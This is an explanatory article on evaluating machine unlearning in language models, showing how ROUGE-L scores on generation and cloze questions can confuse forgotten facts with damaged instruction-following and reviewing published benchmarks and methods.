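# Forgetting and instruction-following in unlearned models: measuring the trade-off with ROUGE-L on generation and cloze tasks

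## What unlearning is and why a low score can mean two things

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data or facts. The idea began with classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs, and later moved to large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 unlearning papers, all published since 2021.

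Privacy is the oldest reason for unlearning. Models memorise personal details from web pages and can repeat them, and European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten". Copyright is another reason: several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) mention this litigation alongside a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that OpenAI later overturned in court. A third reason is to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens. It tends to come from web-scale training data, which developers can only partly filter, and *ConceptGuard* (2026) treats removal after training as the remaining remedy.

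The obvious way to meet such a request is to delete the data and retrain the model, but few can afford to. Pretraining Llama2-7b, a fairly small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of processor time. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made the same model forget the Harry Potter books in about one hour of processor time.

### Forget set, retain set, objective

An unlearning project starts with a forget set, the data or facts the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, comparable material it is meant to keep. A retain-only model, trained without the forget set, shows what successful forgetting would look like, and *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this kind of retraining the gold standard. Under Xu and colleagues' strict definition, unlearning is exact only if it produces the same distribution of model parameters as retraining would, allowing for the randomness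 in both procedures, so matching answers on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

Nobody can produce the retain-only model for a large commercial model, so Qiu and colleagues only require that the unlearned model no longer contain the content of the forget set and that it preserve everything else. Researchers who want to compare against a retain-only model train a model on biographies of invented people, then try to remove some of those biographies through unlearning. They can easily train a second model that never included the biographies to be forgotten.

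Both the forget set and the retain set are hard to specify. In a real privacy case the training data may be unavailable, so whoever compiles the forget set is partly guessing at what the model memorised. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model still leaks any memorised information the set omits, and that including something it never learned changes its parameters needlessly and makes it worse at other tasks. The retain set is even harder to specify because it should cover every fact outside the target, as *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out, and any actual set is only a small sample of those facts.

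Most methods that retrain the model's parameters minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model moves away from the unwanted answers, and the retain loss ℓ_r rises when the model gets worse on the retain set. The weight λ, which is zero or more, sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. When λ is zero, the objective does nothing to preserve performance on the retain set. Raising λ does not always weaken forgetting. In one set of experiments that Xu and colleagues describe, raising the retain weight at first improved both forgetting and general performance, and only further increases weakened forgetting.

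The retain term protects only the kind of text in the retain set. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) uses Wikipedia articles for this set, a fairly common choice. Training on them rewards the model for predicting encyclopaedia prose but does not directly reward it for answering a question in the form the user wanted.

Fan and colleagues sort twelve methods into three families. The first uses gradient ascent, which reverses training by adjusting the parameters to make the forget-set answers less likely. It overshoots easily, so its variants add ordinary training on the retain set or, as in negative preference optimization (NPO), make smaller adjustments once the unwanted answer has become unlikely. The second family changes the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity between input and output. The best-known of these methods,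 RMU, steers those patterns towards a random direction when the input resembles the forget set and keeps them close to the original on retained text. The third, refusal training, uses ordinary training on forget-set questions paired with replies such as "I don't know". The model may still contain the fact it refuses to give, so Xu and colleagues distinguish suppressing an answer from removing the underlying knowledge.

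Eldan and Russinovich illustrate why running training backwards is risky. Suppose the forget set contains a line in which Harry Potter says "My name is Harry". Penalising the word "Harry" there removes little of the model's knowledge of the novels and mostly teaches the model something false about how people continue the phrase "my name is". Most words in any text can likewise be predicted from general knowledge of the language, without the facts someone wants removed.

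### What instruction tuning adds

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It can be fluent and well informed and still be poor at answering questions. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) asked a version of Llama 2 with no chat training what is objectively the best beer in the world. It replied "100% of the beer in the world", then wrote a new question about the most important part of a beer. The model was continuing the page, and a page with one question on it often has another below.

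Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with suitable replies. It teaches a model to follow instructions, which includes answering the prompt, keeping to the requested form, and then stopping. This ability seems partly separate from the model's factual knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the places where a model stores factual knowledge stay largely the same through instruction tuning, while the internal direction tied to refusing changes a good deal. If so, unlearning could in principle remove a fact without harming instruction-following, or harm instruction-following without removing the fact. A method that adjusts parameters throughout the model has no built-in mechanism that favors either outcome.

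### One person, three kinds of question

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) presents a test about invented people for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. One of these people is Lena Forsberg, an environmental scientist who was born in Stockholm, lives in Oslo and has a cat named Saffron. The test uses three forms of question. A classification task is multiple choice, a generation task has the model answer in its own words, and a cloze task has it fill in a blank in a sentence. The questions below follow that pattern, and the answers are made up to show how two differently altered models might reply.

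| Form | Question | Reply if the fact is gone | Reply if the ability to answer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Where does Lena Forsberg live? A. Bergen, B. Oslo, C. Turku, D. Aarhus | A | A |
| Generation | Where does Lena Forsberg live, and what is her job? | I have no information about that person. | Lena Lena Lena Lena Lena |
| Cloze | Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank]. | Bergen | Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank]. |

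The usual measure for free answers is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order, with gaps allowed. Every reply in the last two columns scores zero or close to it. The classification row doesn't show the difference at all, because the usual scoring takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and even a model that can produce only gibberish assigns one of the four options the highest probability.

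The broken cloze reply is plausible. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after an intervention, and lists unfilled blanks, repeated answer options, and prompts restated without an answer among the likely side-effects of unlearning.

### Two causes of one low score

A model can score low on the forget set because it has lost a fact or because it can no longer answer as asked. Unlearning aims to remove the fact without damaging the model's ability to answer. Yao and colleagues made a similar distinction in an appendix, where they wrote that a model can stop producing an unwanted answer because it has forgotten that content or because it has become worse at writing coherent text of any kind. They preferred the former.

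The best-known case of this difficulty is in their own results from 2023. They trained OPT-1.3B on the first Harry Potter book, then applied gradient ascent, with a second term to preserve its behaviour on ordinary fiction. They then prompted it with passages from the book and checked whether it continued them with the original text. The share of prompts that produced leaked text fell from 15% to 0%. The paper prints the model's responses to six of these prompts, and all six are just the word "Harry" repeated. Two larger models, treated the same way, mostly returned blank space.

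Given passages from other novels, the same OPT model still continued with passable dialogue. It had not collapsed completely, although retellings can make it sound as if it had. The damage stayed near the forget set, which is where the score was taken.

Whether the result counts as success depends on the goal. Yao and colleagues had only examples of unwanted text, none of good replies, and they wanted the output to differ from the unwanted text as much as possible. "Harry Harry Harry" meets that goal very well. It fails if the goal is to match a retain-only model, which was never trained on the book and would continue the passage with a plausible story of its own. Such a model would not keep repeating the hero's name, so the repetition still shows which text the unlearned model was supposed to forget.

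In another experiment in the same paper, the damage did spread. After about a thousand rounds of gradient ascent on harmful questions, with nothing to protect ordinary behaviour, the model gave nonsense answers to harmless questions too. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "Answer" repeatedly.

Eldan and Russinovich's model from the same month fails differently. When asked who Harry Potter is, it answers that he is a British actor, writer and director. This is false, but it is the kind of answer the question called for, and the model's scores on common benchmarks hardly changed. Yao and colleagues objected that no answer is better than a wrong one, and they may be right where users are concerned. The case is still useful for measurement because the model seems to have forgotten a fact but still follows instructions, although later analyses found traces of the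 books in it.

These early results come from models long since surpassed, but the same ambiguity appears in newer ones. Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct one multiple-choice question about viruses after unlearning with NPO and again after unlearning with RMU. Both versions switched from the correct option to the same wrong one, so a multiple-choice test would score them equally on that question. When they were asked to answer freely, the NPO version repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU version produced an irrelevant sentence fragment. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that one example proves little about how often this happens.

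Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *PPU-Bench*. They used gradient ascent to make Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent multimodal model, forget 30% of a set of public figures. When forget-set questions came with a picture, the model's output was garbled in all three question forms, and its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 90.07% to 0.04%. When the same questions came as text alone, it still picked the right option about 60% of the time, as it had before unlearning. The model still knew about these people but had lost the ability to use pictures. *PPU-Bench* rightly prints a dash instead of a score wherever the output was garbled, because zeros would have made this look like the best forgetting in the column.

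### What a judge of an unlearned model has to do

An evaluator cannot distinguish the two causes using the forget-set score alone, so they have to gather other evidence, roughly in this order.

1. Check that the original model knew the facts at all. Guang and colleagues discarded questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered poorly before any unlearning.
2. Write generation and cloze questions for both the forget set and the retain set, in several wordings, because Peleg and colleagues warn that facts can resurface under a paraphrase.
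3. Score the answers with ROUGE-L, next to those of the original model and, where one exists, the retain-only model.
4. Where a score fell, read the answers, and see whether the retain set fell with it.
5. Test instruction-following directly, on tasks that have nothing to do with either set.
6. Test whether the model still uses a passage or picture placed in front of it, and still answers in the way users expect.
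7. Weigh the losses against the forgetting, with limits fixed beforehand. Xu and colleagues would pass a model only if what remains of the target stays under one limit, retained performance stays above another, and unintended change elsewhere stays under a third.

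## Writing the generation and cloze questions

No form of question tests knowledge alone. Each also requires some other ability, and how much it requires depends on the form.

### What each form requires

Multiple choice requires the least of the model, which only has to rank the option letters and doesn't have to write anything. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) require only this ranking in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*.

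To answer a question freely, the model has to treat the prompt as a question, begin a relevant reply and stop at a sensible point. Every extra instruction makes this harder. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of unlearning in several languages, describes a test in which the model had to reply in a different language from the question. Scores fell on both the forget set and the retain set, so some of the drop came from the difficulty of replying in another language rather than better forgetting.

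A cloze item such as "Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank] with a cat named Saffron" contains no request. The model has to treat the bracket as a gap, use the words on both sides, and return only "Oslo". A model that has reverted to continuing text may retain the fact that she lives in Oslo but write another sentence about the cat instead.

But a cloze sentence gives more help with the fact itself, because the surrounding words narrow down what could fit. Cloze items can therefore be easier than open questions for a healthy model and harder for a damaged one.

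The label "fill-in-the-blank" also covers rather different tasks. The sample blanks in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) include two candidate phrases in brackets, and the model has to copy the right one. This is closer to a two-option multiple-choice question than to the Lena Forsberg item, so results from the two shouldn't be pooled.

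### From readability test to memory test

Wilson Taylor, a communications researcher, devised the cloze test in 1953 to measure how readable a text was. He deleted words at regular intervals and counted how many of them readers could restore. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues used sentences with a missing word to test which facts language models had learned in training. Some models of that time, such as Google's BERT, had been trained to restore hidden words, so the task resembled their training. Today's chat models learn mostly by predicting the next word, so they have to infer that a gap in the middle of a sentence is meant to be filled.

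Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested unlearning with fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. The knowledge to remove was about 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. GPT-4 drafted both kinds of question from each person's Wikipedia page. Each blank was a sentence from the page with a fact replaced by underscores, while the open questions reworded the material. The researchers kept only the questions that LLaMA3 8B could already answer, then checked those by hand. This left 3,268 blanks and 2,879 open questions, along with 6,984 prompts designed to elicit facts the model seemed to have forgotten. The researchers regard the blanks as a test of recalling training text and the open questions as a test of using what the model knows.

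Before unlearning, Llama 3 scored 85.9 out of 100 on the fill-in-the-blank items and 76.4 on the questions. After refusal training, it scored 72.7 and 13.4. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model had lost the ability to use the knowledge but still stored it. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to decline questions, but still completed sentences with blanks because they don't look like questions.

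Another result from Jin and colleagues supports the simpler explanation. They also tested a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and only instructs the model, in the prompt, to behave as if it had forgotten the person. Question scores fell to 1.9, but blank scores fell only to 26.2. Since the parameters were unchanged, the difference can only reflect how the model applied the instruction to each form. With Phi-3, a smaller model, the same instruction lowered question scores from 47.4 to 34.6 and barely changed blank scores. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how well each follows instructions.

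Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, did without blanks. Their 1,387 documents are short novels written by a language model, biographies of invented people with fake phone and Social Security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They test each document in two ways:

- **Completion.** They cut the document at a random point in its second half, give the model the text before the cut, and use ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original.
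- **Question.** They ask for one short fact, such as a birth date, and accept only an exact match, ignoring capitals. For the novels and real biographies, three other language models first tried to answer each question from the document, and the researchers discarded any question that one of them got wrong.

Completion requires almost no instruction-following, since continuing a text is what a pretrained model does anyway. The questions require more, because under exact matching a model that gives the right date in a full sentence gets no credit. If a model could still complete text but failed the questions, an evaluator would have good reason to suspect damage to instruction-following. In these experiments, every method except NPO drove both scores to zero within ten passes over the data. Scores on the retain set fell along with those on the forget set, although one method later recovered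 some of the loss on the retain set. Since completion failed too, the damage evidently extended beyond instruction-following.

### The same people in four forms

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much apparent forgetting depends on the form of the question, a dependence they call form-dependent bias. Their pilot, based on RWKU, used open questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and multiple choice. They then built a larger benchmark, ORT, which covers 200 prominent people and adds a form in which the model must spell out its answer one character at a time. Spelling matters because models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a spelled-out "author" has the same content as "author" but different tokens.

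The study measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and did not score written answers. It then calculated how far unlearning had reduced that probability relative to the original model. On open questions, for example, refusal training lowered it from 46.06% to 19.29%, a relative drop of 58.12%.

Refusal training and direct preference optimization (DPO) used question-and-answer pairs as training data. DPO rewards a refusal and penalises the model's original answer. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary prose about each person. The table gives the relative drops for Llama3-8B-Instruct on the forget set, with those on the retain set in brackets.

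| Method | Questions | Blanks | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.12% (48.11%) | 34.03% (29.11%) | 5.67% (5.29%) | 19.23% (13.91%) |
| DPO | 48.89% (33.03%) | 27.32% (20.42%) | 4.45% (1.20%) | 11.63% (6.07%) |
| Gradient ascent | 42.47% (8.43%) | 48.95% (20.98%) | 20.03% (8.35%) | 14.62% (4.22%) |
| NPO | 46.81% (6.35%) | 53.37% (21.27%) | 19.63% (6.92%) | 17.33% (5.32%) |

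Ye and colleagues find two patterns of failure. The first, which they call cross-task transfer failure, is that forgetting weakens as the test format differs more from the training format. It is clearest in refusal training, which has a large effect on questions, a smaller one on fill-in-the-blank items and almost none on multiple choice.

The other pattern is unseen token generalization failure, in which the method suppresses the words of an answer but the model can still convey the fact through different tokens. For example, gradient ascent on text about the novelist Stephen King makes "1947", his birth year, less likely. It doesn't suppress the letter A, so the model can still pick option A when that option is 1947. Accordingly, gradient ascent reduces performance by 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20.03% on multiple choice.

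The blanks and the multiple-choice items ask for the same facts, as do the open questions and the spelled-out answers, so those comparisons are clean. The comparison between questions and blanks is less firm because it may partly reflect different facts. Multiple choice also has a floor, since with four options a model that knew nothing would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. Llama 3 started at 71.48%, so even perfect forgetting would lower that probability by only 65%. Gradient ascent achieved about 31% of that possible drop and refusal training about 9%. With this adjustment, the bias is smaller for gradient ascent but does not disappear.

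The design also leaves open whether the methods differ because of how they train or what they train on, since the refusal methods were trained only on question-and-answer pairs and the others only on prose. Results from Paul and colleagues suggest that the training text matters for both kinds of method. They wrote two sets of differently phrased questions about the same scientific claims and unlearned on one set at a time. Gradient ascent with a retain term lowered OLMo-3-7B's ROUGE-L from 97.54 to 71.70 on the first set, but only from 93.92 to 93.51 on the second.

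With refusal training in particular, most of the apparent forgetting is a general reluctance to answer. In every form, the probability of the correct answer fell almost as much for people the model was meant to remember as for those it was meant to forget. Ye and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes refused questions unrelated to the forget set.

Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective, but under both, scores fell about 21% on retain-set blanks and only 6% to 8% on retain-set questions. Filling in a blank may be a more fragile skill than answering a question. Jin and colleagues don't find the same gap with ROUGE-L. In their test of closely related facts that the model should keep, gradient ascent lowered scores by similar amounts, from 95.6 to 84.6 on blanks and from 85.3 to 73.6 on questions.

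A low probability for the correct answer, like a low ROUGE-L score, can mean either that the model has forgotten the answer or that it is broken. On Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 79.51% on the forget set and by 71.56% on the retain set. Ye and colleagues rightly attribute most of this reduction to general damage. In one of their examples, the NPO version of Llama 3 was given a fill-in-the-blank question about Stephen King and produced no meaningful text.

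The paper's own method, ROCR, edits the model to treat one person as another. After ROCR redirected Stephen King to Donald Trump, the model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel. This answer is wrong but well-formed, as an evaluator would hope. ROCR cut the probability of the correct answer by 71.47% on questions and kept every retain-set loss on Llama 3 below 8%, but its drop on multiple choice was still only 24.50%.

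### Rewording and pairing the items

Light paraphrasing seems to affect scores much less on the forget set than on the retain set. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, scores on reworded forget-set questions stayed within 3.7 percentage points of the originals, while the gaps on the retain set reached 20.7 points. An evaluator who uses only one wording may therefore judge forgetting fairly well but overestimate how much the model has kept.

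Larger changes in wording expose more retained knowledge. Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions and reversed ones, which give the fact and ask for the person or event it belongs to. "Which environmental scientist has a cat named Saffron?" would be a reversed question. Three methods, including NPO and RMU, had looked successful on an older test, but their forget rates (lower is better) were at least 92% with the new questions.

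*Cascade* (2026) uses a method that others could copy. It takes 400 questions from TOFU, a test about invented authors, and asks the model for the same fact in eleven ways: the original question, one paraphrase, and three versions each of an indirect question, a prompt with clues or blanks, and an explicit attempt to extract the answer. The paper also averages the results for these five types into a single figure, which makes methods easier to rank but hides the differences between types that an evaluator needs to see.

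Wide forgetting can also be a bad sign. When Paul and colleagues applied NPO with a retain term to Llama 3 to remove claims from retracted papers, training on one question set lowered the scores on both sets from about 88 to about 36. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell from 64.75 to 51.05, so some of the drop may come from general damage rather than removal of the claims.

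Each forget item should have a retain partner in the same form, because the ORT figures show that a drop in scores on retain-set questions cannot serve as a baseline for a drop on forget-set blanks. If the test has a blank for where Lena Forsberg lives, it should also have one, in the same position, for where someone in the retain set lives.

Some partners should be close to the target. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that must forget who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Other partners should share only a word with the target. When Peleg and colleagues used the Challenger disaster as a forget topic, most methods also damaged answers to unrelated questions containing the word "Challenger".

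Duplicate questions can end up in both the forget and retain sets, so the model is trained to forget and remember the same thing. Khan and colleagues found that the image test MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. A random split leaves about half of the forget questions in the retain set.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes a fixed rule for turning existing multiple-choice items into open questions: delete the options, leave the question as it is, and use the text of the correct option as the reference answer. Because the wording stays the same, any difference in score comes from the question format. The rule doesn't work for questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which make no sense without the options.

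For multimodal models, each item also needs a version with a picture and a version in text alone. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that after RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.66 on cloze questions with a picture and 76.88 on those in text alone. The paper attributes this gap to the model no longer recognising the subject in the picture, though it retained the facts. Its multiple-choice scores were 2.48 with a picture and 83.91 without. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers to picture questions altogether, which is a different fault from failing to recognise the subject.

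### Sample answers and unfilled blanks

One or two worked examples at the top of the prompt show the model what form the reply should take. For a cloze test, "The capital of France is [Blank]", followed by "Paris", shows that the reply should fill the gap and that one word is enough. Researchers routinely do this in general tests. Jin and colleagues, for instance, put six examples before each trivia question.

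The examples must not concern the forget set. Jin and colleagues include a sample question and answer about the target person among their nine kinds of attack, because it can lead the model to reveal more. Examples about the retain set could give questions on that set an unfair advantage, so examples from neutral general knowledge are safest.

Sample answers also hide damage to instruction-following, since a model that can fill in blanks only after seeing examples has lost some of that ability. It therefore makes sense to run the test both with and without them. If the score recovers with examples, the model had kept the facts but could no longer follow the format unaided. If the score stays low, either the facts are gone or the damage is too severe for examples to repair.

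For every prompt, the evaluator should record separately whether the model filled the blank and whether its answer was correct. If the model answers "Bergen" for the blank about Lena Forsberg's home, the blank is filled but the answer is wrong. If it returns the sentence with the bracket still in place, the blank is unfilled. "I don't know" should have its own category because it may be the intended result after refusal training.

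Suppose the original model fills 98 of 100 blanks and gets 60 right, while the unlearned model fills 50 and gets 30 right. The overall score halves, but accuracy on filled blanks only falls from 61% to 60%. Most of the loss probably comes from the unlearned model leaving more blanks empty. To confirm this, the evaluator would have to compare both models on the 50 blanks the unlearned model filled, since those may be easier than the rest.

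### When the cloze score starts low

Cloze scores are often poor even before unlearning. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) report baseline scores on MLLMU-Bench in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. With 5% of the people in the forget set, LLaVA-1.5-7B filled 25.81% of the forget-set blanks correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B filled 28.80%. Their ROUGE-L scores on free-form answers were 0.645 and 0.710.

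A low score before unlearning leaves little forgetting to measure. Gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's cloze accuracy on the forget set from 25.81% to 17.19%, a drop of a third but fewer than nine blanks in a hundred. The model had already failed on about three-quarters of the blanks, and those items can't be used to measure forgetting.

The low start may come from weak initial training or from trouble filling in blanks. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports very low exact-match scores on MLLMU-Bench and a similar benchmark, and concludes that the models never properly learned the personal details they were later supposed to forget. Khan and colleagues also found too little memorisation. They require a gap of at least 0.15 on a check defined against a retain-only model, but MLLMU-Bench reached only 0.13 under their training recipe. Their questions were all multiple choice, so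 trouble with blanks cannot explain that result.

The other possible cause is that the model knew some of the facts but handled the blanks badly. The higher ROUGE-L scores on free answers don't settle this, because a long answer can score higher just by repeating words from the question. Control items such as "The capital of France is [Blank]" would help, because if the original model can't complete them either, the problem is the format.

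Evaluators usually keep only the items that the original model answers correctly, and they have to repeat this filtering for each model. Jin and colleagues filtered their items with LLaMA3 8B, and Phi-3 scored only 47.1 on the same blanks before unlearning. Filtering also introduces a bias, because some correct answers are lucky and the model would score lower on a second run even without unlearning. Evaluators can allow for this by selecting items with one wording, scoring them with another, and applying the same filter to the retain set.

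Alternatively, researchers can train the original model until it answers everything in the test correctly. Ramakrishna and colleagues' models reproduced both sets perfectly before unlearning began. This removes the problem of low starting scores, but facts taught this way may be easier to remove than facts that appeared many times in pretraining. Paul and colleagues saw a hint of this in their data, where claims from papers the model had learned less thoroughly were easier to forget.

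## Scoring the answers with ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to grade automatic summaries by the words they share with a human-written summary of the same text. Unlearning researchers use it similarly, comparing a model's answer with the correct one. The L in ROUGE-L refers to the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

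### How the score works

To find the LCS, software compares the two texts word by word. Let L(i, j) be the LCS of the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the answer. If word i of the reference matches word j of the answer, L(i, j) is L(i−1, j−1) plus one. Otherwise, it is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The LCS of the two texts is the value of L for their full lengths. The usual software ignores capitalization and punctuation.

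With m words in the reference and n words in the answer, the LCS gives three scores:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}}{m+n}$$

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer that appears in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller of the two.

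Papers differ in whether they report ROUGE-L recall or F1. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses recall. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software library for unlearning tests, uses F1 in its settings for word-for-word copying from books. If an answer contains a whole ten-word reference followed by twenty other words, its recall is 1.0 but its F1 is only 0.5. Recall suits a search for leaks, since a secret is leaked however much other text surrounds it. F1 is more useful for checking whether a model still answers in the form the user wanted, because it falls when the model keeps writing past the answer.

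### One reference, five replies

Take as the reference "The individual is a Software Engineer, skilled in their field", which has ten words.

| Reply | Words | LCS | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual is a Software Engineer | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| This person is an environmental scientist | 6 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| I am not able to share you the information | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
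| What is the name of the person | 7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| The individual is a Marine Biologist, skilled in their field | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The reply about an environmental scientist is a wrong answer, the reply about sharing information is a refusal, and the question about a name is garbled output. All three have a recall of 0.1 because each matches the reference on only one word, "is" or "the". (The garbled reply contains both words, but in the opposite order from the reference, so only one counts.) F1 differs slightly among them only because the replies differ in length, so the score cannot distinguish forgetting from refusal or collapse.

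The "marine biologist" answer is false, but it scores higher than the short correct answer because it copies the reference's phrasing. Such answers make a model seem to remember facts it has lost, which makes successful forgetting look like failure on the forget set and hides unwanted forgetting on the retain set.

Recall also depends on the length of the answer. "The individual is a Software Engineer" gives the only fact that anyone would ask about but still loses 40% of the recall. If unlearning makes a model's answers shorter, its retain-set recall can fall even if it hasn't lost any facts. Long replies have an advantage because they have more chances to include common words such as "is", "a" and "in" in the right order.

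On cloze questions the reference is often one or two words, so ROUGE-L is close to exact match. If the reference is "Oslo", the reply "Oslo" scores 1, while "Bergen" and an unfilled blank both score 0. With a two-word reference, recall can also be 0.5, as when the reply is "York" and the reference is "New York". The choice between recall and F1 matters most when the model returns the whole sentence. "Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo" has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.33, so under F1 a correct answer loses two-thirds of the credit for being in the wrong format. However, recall also gives full marks to "not Oslo".

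### The same errors in published results

Xu, Zhao and colleagues criticise ROUGE-L for treating every word as equally important, which makes it sensitive to length and superficial wording. Their results also show how well a collapsed model can do on it. They unlearned Llama-2-7b-chat on KnowUnDo, a set of questions about sensitive personal details that GPT-4 generated, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the question. These are the results on the forget set:

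| Model | ROUGE-L recall | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.24 | 4.65 | 3.49 |
| ReLearn | 0.30 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

ReLearn, the paper's own method, trains the model on vague but relevant replacement answers. When asked how fans can contact Priya Gupta, an invented person, the original model gave an email address and a street address, while a version trained with gradient ascent answered "at at at at". Gradient ascent would rank first among these models by forget-set ROUGE-L, although its fluency score is close to the minimum.

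Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) object in *Revisiting the Past* that ROUGE-L gives credit for shared wording even when the fact is wrong. They worked with TOFU, a test about invented authors in which the answers are full sentences but only a few words state the fact. In one of their examples, the model kept the form of the answer but got the fact wrong, and ROUGE-L still suggested that forgetting had failed.

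Their results also show that the target score should be above zero. A retain-only model, which never learned the facts, still scored 0.37 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.39 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by guessing plausibly in the style of the test. RMU scored much lower, at 0.14 and 0.19. Rezaei and colleagues report that it often refused questions about the forget-set authors, and they point out that these refusals could reveal who was in the forget set. Treating lower scores as better would still rank RMU above the retain-only model.

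Comparing with the retain-only score is a clear improvement, but a model can match that score while still remembering many of the answers. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the correct word, scored 0.39 on OLMo-2-7B, close to the retain-only model's 0.37. But when GPT-4o compared each UNDIAL answer with the true answer, the retain-only model's answer and several false ones, it picked the true answer as the closest match 52% of the time. A model could average 0.4 if half its answers were still correct and scored about 0.7, while the other half had collapsed to about 0.1. An evaluator should therefore look at the spread of scores as well as the mean.

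*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a software library and comparison of unlearning methods for multimodal models, reports a stranger result for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench. One method, MANU, removes neurons that seem to matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It raised ROUGE-L from 0.242 to 0.402 on the forget set and from 0.231 to 0.430 on one part of the retain set, while cloze accuracy on the forget set fell slightly, from 13.54% to 12.50%. Removing neurons probably didn't teach the model new facts about the people in the benchmark. It more likely changed the length or phrasing of the model's answers, though confirming this would require reading them.

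Most tests also score one answer per question, although a model with some randomness in its output can answer differently each time. Yan Scholten, Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn argued in 2024 that a single deterministic answer can miss leaks that repeated sampling reveals. Suppose a model gives a garbled reply that scores 0.1 nine times out of ten and the full correct answer once. Its mean score is 0.19, which looks like good forgetting, but its maximum is 1.0. A fact that appears in 5% of answers has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in twenty attempts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues average three runs, which gives a steadier estimate of typical behaviour but dilutes a rare leak. The maximum is more relevant when the goal is privacy, while the average is a better guide to retained ability because users mostly see typical answers.

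### Measures to use beside ROUGE-L

No single replacement fixes all of these faults, so researchers add measures that each target one of them.

To check whether an answer contains the key facts, Xu, Zhao and colleagues have a language model extract the important entities from the reference and the answer, then calculate what share of the reference's entities appear in the answer. Because the same entity can be worded differently, they match entities by semantic similarity. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. In the example above, "Software Engineer" would count and "skilled in their field" would matter little. Measuring semantic similarity between whole sentences is a weaker check, because the software engineer and marine biologist sentences have so much in common that they would probably be rated as similar.

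To test entailment, a natural language inference model predicts whether the first of two texts implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The order matters. The ten-word reference implies "The individual is a Software Engineer", but this short answer doesn't imply the whole reference, because it leaves out the person's skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues put the model's answer first when they measure forgetting and the reference first when they measure retention.

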